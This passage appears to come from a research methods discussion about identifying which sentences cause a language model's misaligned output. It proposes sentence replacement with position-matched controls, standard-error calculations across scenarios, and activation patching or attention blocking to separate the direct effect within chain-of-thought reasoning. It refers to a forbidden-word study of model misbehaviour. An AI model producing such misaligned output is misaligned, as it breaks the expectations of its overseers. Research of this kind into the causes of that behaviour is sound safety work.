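With 100 replies per version, the whole test would take 30,000 replies. If the advantage of the most attended sentence over its position-matched control varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average advantage would have a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a 10-point advantage easily. The standard error has to be calculated across scenarios because even 100 replies to one prompt provide little information about replies to another.

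Regenerating all the text after a changed sentence measures only the sentence's total effect. If the model writes a chain of thought, the experimenters should also measure the direct effect. They can do this by keeping the reasoning fixed and either patching activations at the sentence's position, starting from the earliest layers, or blocking the answer from attending to the sentence. For sentences within the reasoning, they can resume generation just before the sentence instead of writing a replacement.

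Replacing one sentence at a time can miss causes when several sentences are each enough to produce the misaligned output, because the remaining ones still produce it. Replacing the three most attended sentences together, and three control sentences together for comparison, would catch such causes. Computing the same attention ranking in runs that ended harmlessly would show whether the highly attended sentences are specific to misbehaviour, which they were not in the forbidden-word study.
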